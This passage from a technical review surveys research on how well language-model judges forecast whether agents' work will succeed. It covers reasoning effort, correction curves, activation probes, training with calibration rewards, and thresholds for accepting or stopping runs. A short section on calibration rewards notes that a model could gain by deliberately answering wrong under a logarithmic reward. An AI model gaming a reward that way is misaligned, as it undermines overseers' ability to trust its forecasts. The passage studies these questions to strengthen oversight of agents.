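Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether more reasoning helps by varying Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and guessed whether the panel's experts had labelled their confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high.

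The model's accuracy was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The early gain was only ten more correct labels out of 300 statements. Overconfidence rose more clearly. The model's average label was 6% above the experts' average with no thinking and 21% above it at 384 tokens. On a second set of statements, about whether substances cause cancer, this gap rose from 16% to 36%.

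"Calibration" has a different meaning here, because the model was guessing how confident other people were, not giving a probability that its own answer was right. A judge could overestimate scientists' confidence in climate findings and still be well calibrated in its forecasts about patches.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for its confidence in its own answers to 47 trick questions. The model answered with no reasoning, two or three sentences of reasoning, a structured solution, or a thorough exploration of several approaches. They report that expected calibration error (ECE) was highest with brief reasoning, at 0.104, compared with 0.044 with no reasoning and 0.015 with the most reasoning.

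These ECE figures can't be right. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which was 0.49 with no reasoning. Contrary to the paper's title, that gap fell to 0.25 with the most reasoning, because accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. This improvement is uncertain, since only 42% of all responses could be scored, and the paper warns that uncertain answers may have been more likely to drop out. The paper tests a larger model only without reasoning.

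A broader test found that more reasoning had little effect in either direction. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on estimating 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. For each statistic, the models gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Across the nine models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high widened the ranges but didn't significantly improve how often they contained the true value.

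Some models did benefit from more reasoning. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort, then barely changed at high effort. Other comparisons in the study are harder to interpret because the models skipped different questions at different effort levels. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model left 89% of the questions unanswered because it used up its budget, and the questions it did answer were probably easier.

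More reasoning also helps some judges of mathematical proofs but not others. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grade on 84% of 200 proofs at its default setting. Using about four times as much reasoning quadrupled the cost and changed ten verdicts, five for the better and five for the worse. The open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% to 84% agreement as its reasoning effort rose from minimal to the highest setting. Gemini may already have been doing as much reasoning as the task needed at its default setting.

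*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is weak evidence that reasoning harms calibration, though it is sometimes cited for that claim. It had models forecast 300 events from a prediction market. GPT-5.2 at very high effort had the worst ECE, 0.395, despite writing about 26 times as much as Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best, 0.120. These are different models from different companies, so the gap could have many causes. Running GPT-5.2 at several effort levels would have been a better test.

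### More reasoning about agents' work

The results above, on trivia and climate labels, are probably a poor guide to how much reasoning would help a judge assess an agent's trajectory. A model that doesn't know a fact may have nothing more to examine, whereas a long trajectory contains hundreds of details that a judge could overlook on a quick reading.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. People labelled every step of agents' runs on 305 desktop tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals. The judge received a whole trajectory at once, including up to hundreds of screenshots. For each step, it had to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing and judge whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. The feasibility score is a macro-F1, the average of the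 F1 scores for "feasible" and "infeasible".

| Effort | Output tokens per task | Subgoals with correct completion status | Feasibility score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 83.8% | 67.5 | $189 |
| Low | 2,706 | 89.1% | 65.9 | $193 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 92.9% | 64.1 | $199 |
| High | 4,900 | 93.7% | 65.8 | $206 |
| Extra high | 7,072 | 93.9% | 65.3 | $220 |
| Maximum | 12,004 | 94.1% | 61.9 | $250 |
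| Human annotator | – | 95.6% | 91.6 | – |

A little reasoning made the judge much better at telling what the agent had completed, but more reasoning added very little. Medium effort removed over half of the errors and raised the cost by only about 5%, because most of the cost came from reading the trajectory. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models improved less evenly. Terra judged 91.5% of subgoals correctly with no reasoning, 89.1% with low effort and 93.9% with maximum effort.

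With more reasoning, however, the rate at which Sol judged the subgoal infeasible moved further from the annotators' rate. Annotators judged it infeasible 15.3% of the time, for instance because a menu lacked the option the task called for. Sol did so 9.7% of the time with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most. More reasoning therefore made Sol better at recognising finished work but also more optimistic about what could be done. A mid-run forecast depends on both judgments, so it could become too high even as the judge gets better at assessing the completed steps.

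Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, since an option may be in a menu nobody has opened. But two people working independently agreed about feasibility far more often than the judge agreed with the annotators. The study records verdicts without probabilities, so it doesn't measure calibration.

In simpler text environments, reasoning also improved estimates of an agent's progress. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, had Qwen3-14B estimate after each step how close the agent was to its goal, with reasoning on and off. Their error measure depends only on how well the estimates correlate with true progress, not on their overall level. Reasoning lowered the error from 0.40 to 0.37 on household tasks, from 0.40 to 0.36 on shopping tasks, and from 0.54 to 0.37 on science experiments. The last gain is roughly equivalent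 to raising the correlation from 0.41 to 0.72. This is good evidence that reasoning can help the same model track an agent's progress, but it doesn't show whether runs given a 70% chance of success would succeed 70% of the time.

### New evidence and elaboration

The explanation for many of these results may be that reasoning improves a forecast when it finds evidence that is more likely if the work succeeds than if it fails, or the reverse. Reasoning that only elaborates the judge's first impression can raise confidence without improving the forecast.

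Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Writing the odds of success as p / (1 − p),

odds after a finding = odds before × P(finding | success) / P(finding | failure).

Suppose a judge gives a patch a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5 to 1. It then traces the code on an empty list, a check that 95% of good patches and 40% of bad ones would pass. If the patch passes, the odds become 1.5 × 0.95 / 0.40 = 3.6, a 78% chance. If it fails, they become 1.5 × 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.125, an 11% chance.

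Suppose the judge instead writes a paragraph on how well the patch follows the project's conventions, and would write a similar one for 90% of good patches and 90% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the forecast should stay at 60%. A judge that raises it to 78% has become overconfident because its own text sounded convincing, much as an answerer's reasoning persuaded judges in other experiments.

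A judge can get new evidence without using tools. In the first example, the judge already had the code but had to work through it to determine what it would do. For the same reason, Bohnet and colleagues' judge of block-stacking plans improved when it had to write out the state after every action, while a general request to reason through the plan hardly helped.

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a similar account of elaboration, which they call hypothesis lock-in. The first few words of a model's reasoning commit it to an answer, and every later word is more likely to support that answer. If the model can never revise its first guess, more text raises its confidence but not its accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes revise their guesses, and the accuracy gain in their data shows this.

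The best support for the explanation comes from another edit by Yoon and colleagues, who cut the passages in which R1-Distill-Qwen considered other answers or backtracked, leaving only the argument for its final answer. On trivia, accuracy stayed at 73%, but ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning (0.15). Adding "Wait" to the end of the reasoning to make the model continue didn't reliably improve calibration. The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. The gains on finished subgoals in OSWorld-Pro also fit the explanation, since a long trajectory has plenty of evidence to find.

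The evidence on web search is mixed. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label in brackets straight after the statement, and the study reports no check on whether the model had found the original sentence and copied the label.

Search made estimates worse overall in Hobor and colleagues' smaller trial, where the statistics had been computed from raw data and didn't appear in published sources. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 may have improved. Perhaps the models found related figures and relied on them too much. A judge of code could make the same mistake by finding a fix for a similar bug and assuming it applies.

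Other results don't fit the explanation that extra thinking mainly strengthens a first impression. If it did, the ranges in Hobor and colleagues' study should have narrowed with effort, but they widened. Sol's growing optimism about feasibility is also hard to explain this way, because the same reasoning about the same screenshots improved its other judgements. GPT-4o's harshness under the longer prompts can't come from elaboration either, because it gave its verdict before writing anything.

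### Testing a particular judge

These results vary so much between models that anyone relying on a judge should test it directly. The test needs finished work with known outcomes and a judge that forecasts every item several times under different conditions:

- an immediate forecast, with no reasoning or tools
- a large thinking budget without tools
- tools with a small thinking budget
- tools with a large thinking budget
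- a control in which the judge writes an argument of similar length for its first forecast, then forecasts again

The wording should otherwise be identical, and the probability should always come last. Each condition should run at least twice, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong rejections differed by ten points between two runs of the same prompt.

The test compares forecasts on the same item, so differences in difficulty between items cancel out. The main result is the change in the Brier score, which is the average change in squared error per item. Calculating how forecasts moved separately for successes and failures, as in the test of the bug-hunting prompt, helps explain that change.

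| Change from the immediate forecast | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Successes rise and failures fall | The judge found real evidence |
| Both groups fall, or rise, by about the same amount | The judge became stricter, or more lenient |
| Forecasts above 50% rise and those below 50% fall, whatever the outcome | The judge elaborated its first impression |
| Many forecasts change, but about as much between two runs of one condition | The judge is inconsistent |

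If extra reasoning only shifts every forecast by the same amount, a correction based on past outcomes would do at least as well, as with GPT-5.2-Codex's bug-hunting reviews. Extra reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the ranking.

Detecting an improvement of d in the Brier score with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 7.8 × (s / d)² items, where s is the standard deviation of the change in squared error. If s is 0.25, detecting an improvement of 0.05 takes about 200 items, and an improvement of 0.02 takes about 1,200. Several attempts at one task provide less information than the same number of separate tasks, because their errors tend to be related.

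## Correcting a judge and training it on outcomes

When a judge's forecasts are consistently too high or too low, the easiest remedy is to adjust them without changing the judge itself. This requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. If only 40% of the patches that a judge rated at 80% passed, its future forecasts of 80% should be lowered to about 40%.

### Fitting a curve to past outcomes

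Platt scaling makes this correction for every possible forecast at once. As *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes it, the usual method is a logistic regression on the logit of the forecast, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The corrected forecast is

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × logit(p) + b)).

The number b moves all the forecasts up or down, and a spreads them out or squeezes them together. The fitted a and b are the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

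Take a judge whose forecasts centre on 73% when only 35% of patches pass, as with GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro. Both of these corrections bring 73% down to 35%:

| Judge's forecast | Corrected with a = 1, b = −1.61 | Corrected with a = 0.3, b = −0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 29% |
| 73% | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 64% | 44% |

The first correction suits a judge that is too optimistic but separates good patches from bad ones as well as its forecasts imply. The second suits a judge whose 90% patches pass only a little more often than its 50% patches. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have an infinite logit, so they first need to be replaced with values such as 1% or 99%. This matters for judges like Gemini 3 Pro, because Kaddour and colleagues found that its forecasts clustered near 100%.

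In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid more flexible curves because these have more parameters and tend to overfit on datasets the size of a typical software benchmark. Even Platt scaling's two parameters need a fair amount of data. If the true pass rate is 35%, 100 outcomes give an estimate of the overall rate only to within about 9 percentage points either way, and getting within 5 points takes about 350 outcomes. The slope a is even harder to estimate if the judge gives nearly everything the same forecast.

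The curve should also be tested on tasks that weren't used to fit it. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT's standard forecasts to 0.01, but Kaddour and colleagues don't mention separate test tasks. If they fitted and tested the curve on the same 100 tasks, an ECE near zero was almost guaranteed, because the fit makes the mean corrected forecast equal the pass rate in its own data. With 100 tasks for fitting and another 100 for testing, chance differences between the two pass rates would typically produce a gap of about 0.05 between the mean forecast and the pass rate in the test data. The correction surely helps GPT's forecasts, but their ECE on another hundred patches is likely to be above 0.01.

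*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses a safer procedure. It fits the curve on 80% of the data, applies it to the other 20%, and repeats this over five splits. The study measured models' confidence in individual lines and tokens of code. ECE was low after scaling, but only because the corrected forecasts all landed near the base rate, which the study calls "bucket collapse".

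### The limits of a rising curve

As long as a is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If the judge's AUROC is 0.5, its forecasts contain little or no information that a rising curve can use, so the best such curve is close to a flat line at the base rate.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested corrected forecasts on held-out tasks. One forecast used only the average probability that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gave to its own tokens while solving Python problems. After a logistic correction, its ECE was 0.002, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was 0.52, so it barely separated successes from failures. Its Brier score was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 from always forecasting the 35.6% success rate.

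GPT's judge is only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.58. If its forecasts for passing and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width on the logit scale, a perfect correction would give a Brier score of about 0.223, a 2% improvement on the constant forecast's 0.228. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* notes that the German weather service treats a 5% improvement as the minimum for a good forecast.

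Using several curves gets around part of this limit. Lin and colleagues grouped similar pieces of code and fitted a separate curve to each group. They tested this on 14 models that fixed bugs, repaired security flaws or made changes reviewers had asked for. Separate curves improved calibration more for the requested changes than for the other two tasks. They can also change the ranking, because a forecast of 70% might become 80% in one group and 30% in another. The order within each group stays the same.

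Lin and colleagues were correcting the confidence of the model that wrote the code, but the idea of correcting each group separately applies to judges too. As a judge, GPT-4-turbo was too lenient on faulty Java functions and too harsh on correct Python ones, so a single correction curve for both languages would suit neither. Separate curves require a record of outcomes for each group.

In the same study, correcting the probability of the least likely token in a revision gave better-calibrated forecasts than correcting an average over all its tokens. That makes sense for code, where one wrong token can break an otherwise routine change.

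Corrections also go out of date when the agent changes. Suppose the agent improves and its pass rate rises from 35% to 60%. If the judge makes the same kinds of error as before, adding 1.02 to b is enough, which raises a corrected forecast of 20% to 41%. But Li found that judges accept a larger share of failing patches from stronger agents, so the errors probably change too, and the correction needs to be refitted for each new agent.

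### Supplying the base rate

A new judge has no record of past forecasts, but the team using it may know how often similar agents succeed. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models can turn such information into a forecast. The researchers took published results for 10 to 23 agents on each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result, and asked a model to estimate it from the others and from descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. The model answered five times, each time as a different expert, and the forecast was the average of its answers. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points.

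| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Lorenz and Fritz also report expected calibration errors (ECE) of 1.6 to 4.1 points for these two models. These are smaller than the typical miss of 4.5 to 6.1 points in the table because ECE averages the forecasts within each bin, so an overestimate for one agent can cancel an underestimate for another.

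Most of the accuracy came from the agents' names. When the agents and benchmark were anonymous, the correlation between forecast and result was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values are expected because hiding a strong agent lowers the average of the rest, so a forecaster that stays near that average guesses lowest for the best agents. With names and descriptions, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.92. The forecasters evidently used what they already knew about the strength of each agent's underlying model, which would help less with an unfamiliar model. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent in the prompt.

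These forecasts are much more accurate than any judge's forecasts about single patches, but an agent's overall pass rate is easier to predict because luck on individual tasks mostly cancels out in a total. If an agent passes 30 of 100 tasks, a forecast of 30% for its overall rate is exactly right, but a forecast of 30% for each task doesn't identify which 30 will pass. The overall rate also depends heavily on how capable the agent is, while a single outcome can depend on a detail such as whether one line of code handles an empty list.

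The base rate is still useful because Bayes' rule can combine it with a judge's verdict. In Li's test, GPT-6 Sol accepted about 78% of a typical agent's passing patches and 40% of its failing ones. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds of success by 0.78 / 0.40, or about 1.9, and a rejection by 0.22 / 0.60, or about 0.37.

| Agent's pass rate | Forecast after an acceptance | Forecast after a rejection |
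|---|---|---|
| 35% | 51% | 17% |
| 80% | 89% | 60% |

For the stronger agent, even a patch the judge rejects is more likely to pass than fail. The calculation requires only the judge's two error rates and the agent's pass rate, but the error rates must come from similar agents and tasks.

### Features of the whole run

None of this helps much if the judge can't tell good work from bad. Ranking runs more accurately requires a better signal, and one candidate is the agent's uncertainty while it worked. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, record the probability the agent's model gave each token it wrote and reduce these probabilities to 48 numbers per run. Some measure how confidence changes from step to step or varies within a step. Others describe the first and last steps or the length of the run. A logistic regression then weights the 48 numbers to forecast success.

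The table compares a version that drops the less useful features with two simpler methods on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Agents used tools to answer the questions.

| Questions | Measure | Agent's stated confidence | Last step's token probability, rescaled | Features of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
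| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| | Brier score | 0.196 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | ECE | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| | Brier score | 0.523 | 0.258 | 0.213 |
| | AUROC | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | ECE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| | Brier score | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.090 |
| | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The large improvement on Humanity's Last Exam is the least impressive of the three. Temperature scaling, which rescales the last step's probability, normally works like Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, so it can't move a forecast from above 50% to below it. The scores suggest that only about one run in ten succeeded on this benchmark, so any method that could lower its forecasts that far would have looked far better. AUROC rose by only 0.016 here, but on the other two benchmarks it rose by more than 0.05 over the best simple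 method, which suggests that the course of the run contains extra information.

The method needs little training data. On SimpleQA, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs. However, it requires token probabilities from the agent's model. A Gemini 2.5 Pro judge decided which answers were correct and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so the regression may have learned some of that judge's biases.

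A related method needs no past outcomes. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had agents state their confidence at each step, explain any doubts, and keep both in memory for later steps. On simulated household tasks, the ECE of the final stated confidence was 0.109, compared with 0.306 for an ordinary agent. The Brier score improved less, from 0.258 to 0.220. The stored confidence and doubts also affect what the agent does next, so the two agents may not have been forecasting equally hard runs.

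### Reading the agent's activations

A model's activations may hold more information than the token probabilities computed from them. Mammen and colleagues tried two ways of summarising activations, each feeding a logistic regression that makes the forecast. The first uses 28 numbers to describe how far the activations move between points in the run, such as from the agent's reasoning to its action and then to the feedback. The second takes the final-layer activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, and compresses the average to 64 numbers.

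They left the closing "submit" command out of the second method's average so that it couldn't simply learn how finished runs end. Three small coding models attempted about 200 tasks in a Linux shell, 1,000 database queries and 970 Python problems. All forecasts were for runs not used to fit the regression. The table gives AUROC.

| Tasks and model (success rate) | Average token probability | 48 run features | Movement of activations | Activations at actions |
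|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, Qwen 14B (34%) | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Shell, Qwen 7B (30%) | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Shell, DeepSeek 6.7B (23%) | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| Database, Qwen 14B (71%) | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Database, Qwen 7B (67%) | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Database, DeepSeek 6.7B (50%) | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| Python, Qwen 14B (51%) | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
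| Python, Qwen 7B (47%) | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| Python, DeepSeek 6.7B (36%) | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

In every one of the nine settings, one of the two activation methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. The activations at actions were best in eight, and they beat the 48 run features by an average of 0.06 across all nine. The best method improved the Brier score by 7% to 31% compared with always forecasting the success rate. But an activation method had the lowest ECE in only three settings, while the nearly useless token probability had the lowest in four, again because of bucket collapse.

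Each model attempted each task only once, so these AUROCs don't show whether the forecasts recognised easy tasks or good attempts. If questions about the same database appeared in both the training and test sets, the regression could also have learned which databases were hard. A forecast from the activations on the task description alone, before the agent did anything, would have shown how much the run improved the forecast.

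Reading the activations in live use adds almost no time, under 0.05 milliseconds per action by Mammen and colleagues' estimate, because the agent's model computes them anyway. But standard serving software discards them, and companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide them.

Probes can also be trained on a judge's activations instead of the agent's. Radharapu and colleagues trained their linear probes on about 23,000 pairs of answers, and the probes also improved calibration on JudgeBench, a separate set of hard pairs. For Llama 70B, the probes' ECE on JudgeBench was 0.077, compared with 0.145 for stated confidence and 0.224 for the size of the majority over ten runs. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 0.059, 0.107 and 0.198.

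However, the probes barely improved the ranking. On JudgeBench, Llama 70B's AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.581 with the probe and 0.580 with stated confidence. Across seven judges, the probe's advantage was at most 0.02 except for the smallest Llama, and for GPT-OSS 20B the probe did worse than stated confidence. The probe was the only method in the calibration comparison that had learned from known outcomes. Platt scaling on the stated confidence, using the same 23,000 pairs, might have achieved much of the same improvement in calibration, and it would work for judges whose activations aren't available.

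### Rewarding accurate confidence

The most expensive remedy is to retrain the model itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make overconfidence worse, because it typically pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, then subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

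reward = Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of zero, and so never pay the penalty. But if an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

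For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. With logarithmic loss, it can gain by doing so. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0.

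Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. Ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03, and it raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were correct, came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66.

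RLCR's advantage was larger on six other datasets not used in training, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the separate model. But its ECE there was 0.21, so calibration learned on one kind of question carried over only partly to others. The new reward mattered more than asking for reasoning about uncertainty. Adding such reasoning to the ordinarily trained model lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without it had an ECE of 0.09.

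### Training on the outcome of a whole run

An answer is right or wrong as soon as the model gives it, but an agent may take 30 actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Hathidara adapted the idea to this case. At every step, the agent writes its next action and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole run will succeed. When the run ends, its outcome Y becomes the label for all its steps, and a step with confidence c (as a fraction) earns

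1 − (c − Y)².

This is 1 minus the Brier penalty, so an honest forecast again does best. If the chance of success given everything so far is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p.

The first experiments were offline. Hathidara recorded runs by an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent and trained the model on individual steps from them, so the agent never acted on its own new outputs. AUROC over all steps rose in each of three simulated environments:

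| Environment | Stated confidence, untrained | Stated confidence, trained | Step number and output length only | Untrained model's token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Text adventures | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.667 |
| Online shopping | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.806 |

The last two columns compare the trained agent's confidence with two simpler predictors. In two environments, a formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained confidence. The spread of the untrained model's token probabilities, which requires no training, did better on household tasks and came fairly close elsewhere. Training did add information beyond step number and length. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that those two could explain, the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53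 before training.

The form of the reward mattered little for ranking. In the shopping environment, six rewards, including the absolute difference |c − Y|, which isn't a proper score, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. Training without a reward for confidence gave 0.56. Calibration might depend more on the choice of reward, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

Hathidara then trained the agent live on household tasks. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the training compared each attempt with the other five, rewarding both success and accurate confidence. Hathidara tested four versions of the confidence reward, plus a control that rewarded only writing the confidence in the right format.

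| Measure, on 128 new tasks | Untrained | Format only | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC, first step only | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| AUROC within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

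The success rate stayed at about 20%, so the agent didn't lose skill as the forecasts improved. Most of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate, as average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The first three steps of each run are a better test, since about 20% of them belong to successful runs, compared with about 6% of all steps. On those steps, the trained versions' Brier scores were 3% to 12% better than those of a constant forecast at each version's own success rate.

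Some of the remaining error came from the reward itself, because every live version added a small bonus to it. In two versions the bonus pushed confidence away from 0 and 100, and in the other two it rewarded confidence that differed from the group's average. In the simplest version the bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50% and moves the best report from p to (p + 0.2) / 1.4. At a 6% chance of success, the best report is then 19%, close to the 16% average that this version gave. The derivation above is correct for the calibration reward alone, but the agent was trained with the bonus included. Platt scaling afterwards could remove this distortion.

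### Easy tasks and late steps

Hathidara's distinction between comparing attempts across tasks and comparing them within a task matters for every trained judge. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at an easy task and succeeds in five, then six at a hard task and succeeds in one. A judge that forecasts 83% for every attempt at the easy task and 17% for every attempt at the hard one is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83. But its AUROC within each task is 0.5, because it gives every attempt at the same task the same forecast.

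Late steps similarly make forecasts look better than they are. In the household tasks, 20% of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, but those runs contained only 6% of its steps, so failed runs were about four times as long. A forecast that simply falls with every step will therefore rank steps well over a whole run. But it is of little use to a controller at the start, when stopping a run that will fail would save the most steps.

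Live training improved the agent's forecasts most clearly at the first step. Before training, the agent started with about the same confidence on every task. After training, its first forecast, made before it had received any feedback, separated tasks it would probably solve from tasks it would probably fail. Over the first three steps, the improvement in telling tasks apart was statistically significant in only one of the four versions, and the format-only control did about as well as the other three.

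None of the four versions showed a detectable improvement within tasks. Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main measure before the experiment, and no version met the criterion. Only tasks with both successes and failures count toward this measure, and each comparison with the untrained agent had just 7 to 13 of them, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

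In a repeat of the experiment in the text adventures, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by a statistically significant 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison. Hathidara doesn't credit this gain to the calibration reward. The trained agent's average was only 0.51, no better than guessing, and the format-only control reached 0.52.

The training method is a plausible explanation. When all six attempts at a task fail, the judge has no successful attempt to compare with the failures, so it can learn only to lower its confidence for that task. A judge that must choose between attempts needs training groups with both successful and failed attempts, and a test that compares attempts at the same task and the same step.

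## Using forecasts to accept, select or reward work

People can use a success forecast to decide whether to accept a piece of work, to pick the best of several attempts, or to reward an agent during training. An error that is harmful in one of these uses may not matter in another. If a judge adds 20 points to every forecast, it may cause bad patches to be merged, but it won't change which of ten attempts has the highest forecast.

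### Setting a threshold for acceptance

Let L be the cost of accepting bad work and G the cost of rejecting good work, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the work has probability p of success, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average and rejecting it costs pG. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < pG, which is the same as p > L / (L + G).

If a bad merge costs four times as much as a lost good patch (L = 4, G = 1), the threshold is 0.8.

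This assumes that p is the real chance of success. Suppose the patches a judge rates at 0.8 succeed only 35% of the time, a gap close to the one Kaddour and colleagues found for GPT-5.2-Codex. The expected loss is then 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 for accepting such a patch and 0.35 for rejecting it. A team that trusts the forecast and accepts therefore loses an average of 2.25 more per patch than if it had rejected them.

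A wrong decision adds an expected loss of (L + G) times the distance between the true chance and the threshold. Forecast errors add no loss when the forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold. If the forecast is 0.95 and the true chance is 0.85, accepting is still right. If the forecast is 0.6 and the true chance is 0.9, the team rejects the patch and takes an expected loss of 0.9 instead of the 0.4 from accepting it. ECE is therefore a poor guide to the losses a judge will cause, because it counts errors far from the threshold as heavily as errors that change a decision.

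Many teams can also send a patch to a human reviewer. If a review costs R and always leads to the right decision, it is worthwhile when accepting and rejecting automatically would each have an expected cost above R. The team should then accept patches whose forecast probability of success is above 1 − R/L, reject those below R/G, and review the rest. With R = 0.2 and the costs above, these thresholds are 0.95 and 0.2. Real reviewers make mistakes, as METR's study of maintainers showed, so the range worth reviewing is narrower in practice.

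### Stopping a run with a limit on false alarms

A judge can also score an unfinished run after every step, so that the user can stop runs that are likely to fail. One simple rule is to stop a run when its forecast chance of success falls below 1%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can stop more than 1% of the runs that would have succeeded, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated.

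In one example, the judge forecasts a 0.5% chance of success for 99% of runs and 50% for the rest. Out of 20,000 runs, 19,800 get the low forecast and 99 of them succeed. The other 200 get the high forecast and 100 of them succeed. Stopping every run with the low forecast loses 99 of the 199 successes, about half. Repeated checks lose even more, because a run that would succeed has to stay above the stopping threshold at every check.

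E-valuator turns any judge's scores into a stopping rule that limits false alarms, meaning stops to runs that would have succeeded. The user collects finished runs with known outcomes and splits them into two halves. The first half is for estimating how much more typical a sequence of scores is of failed runs than of successful ones:

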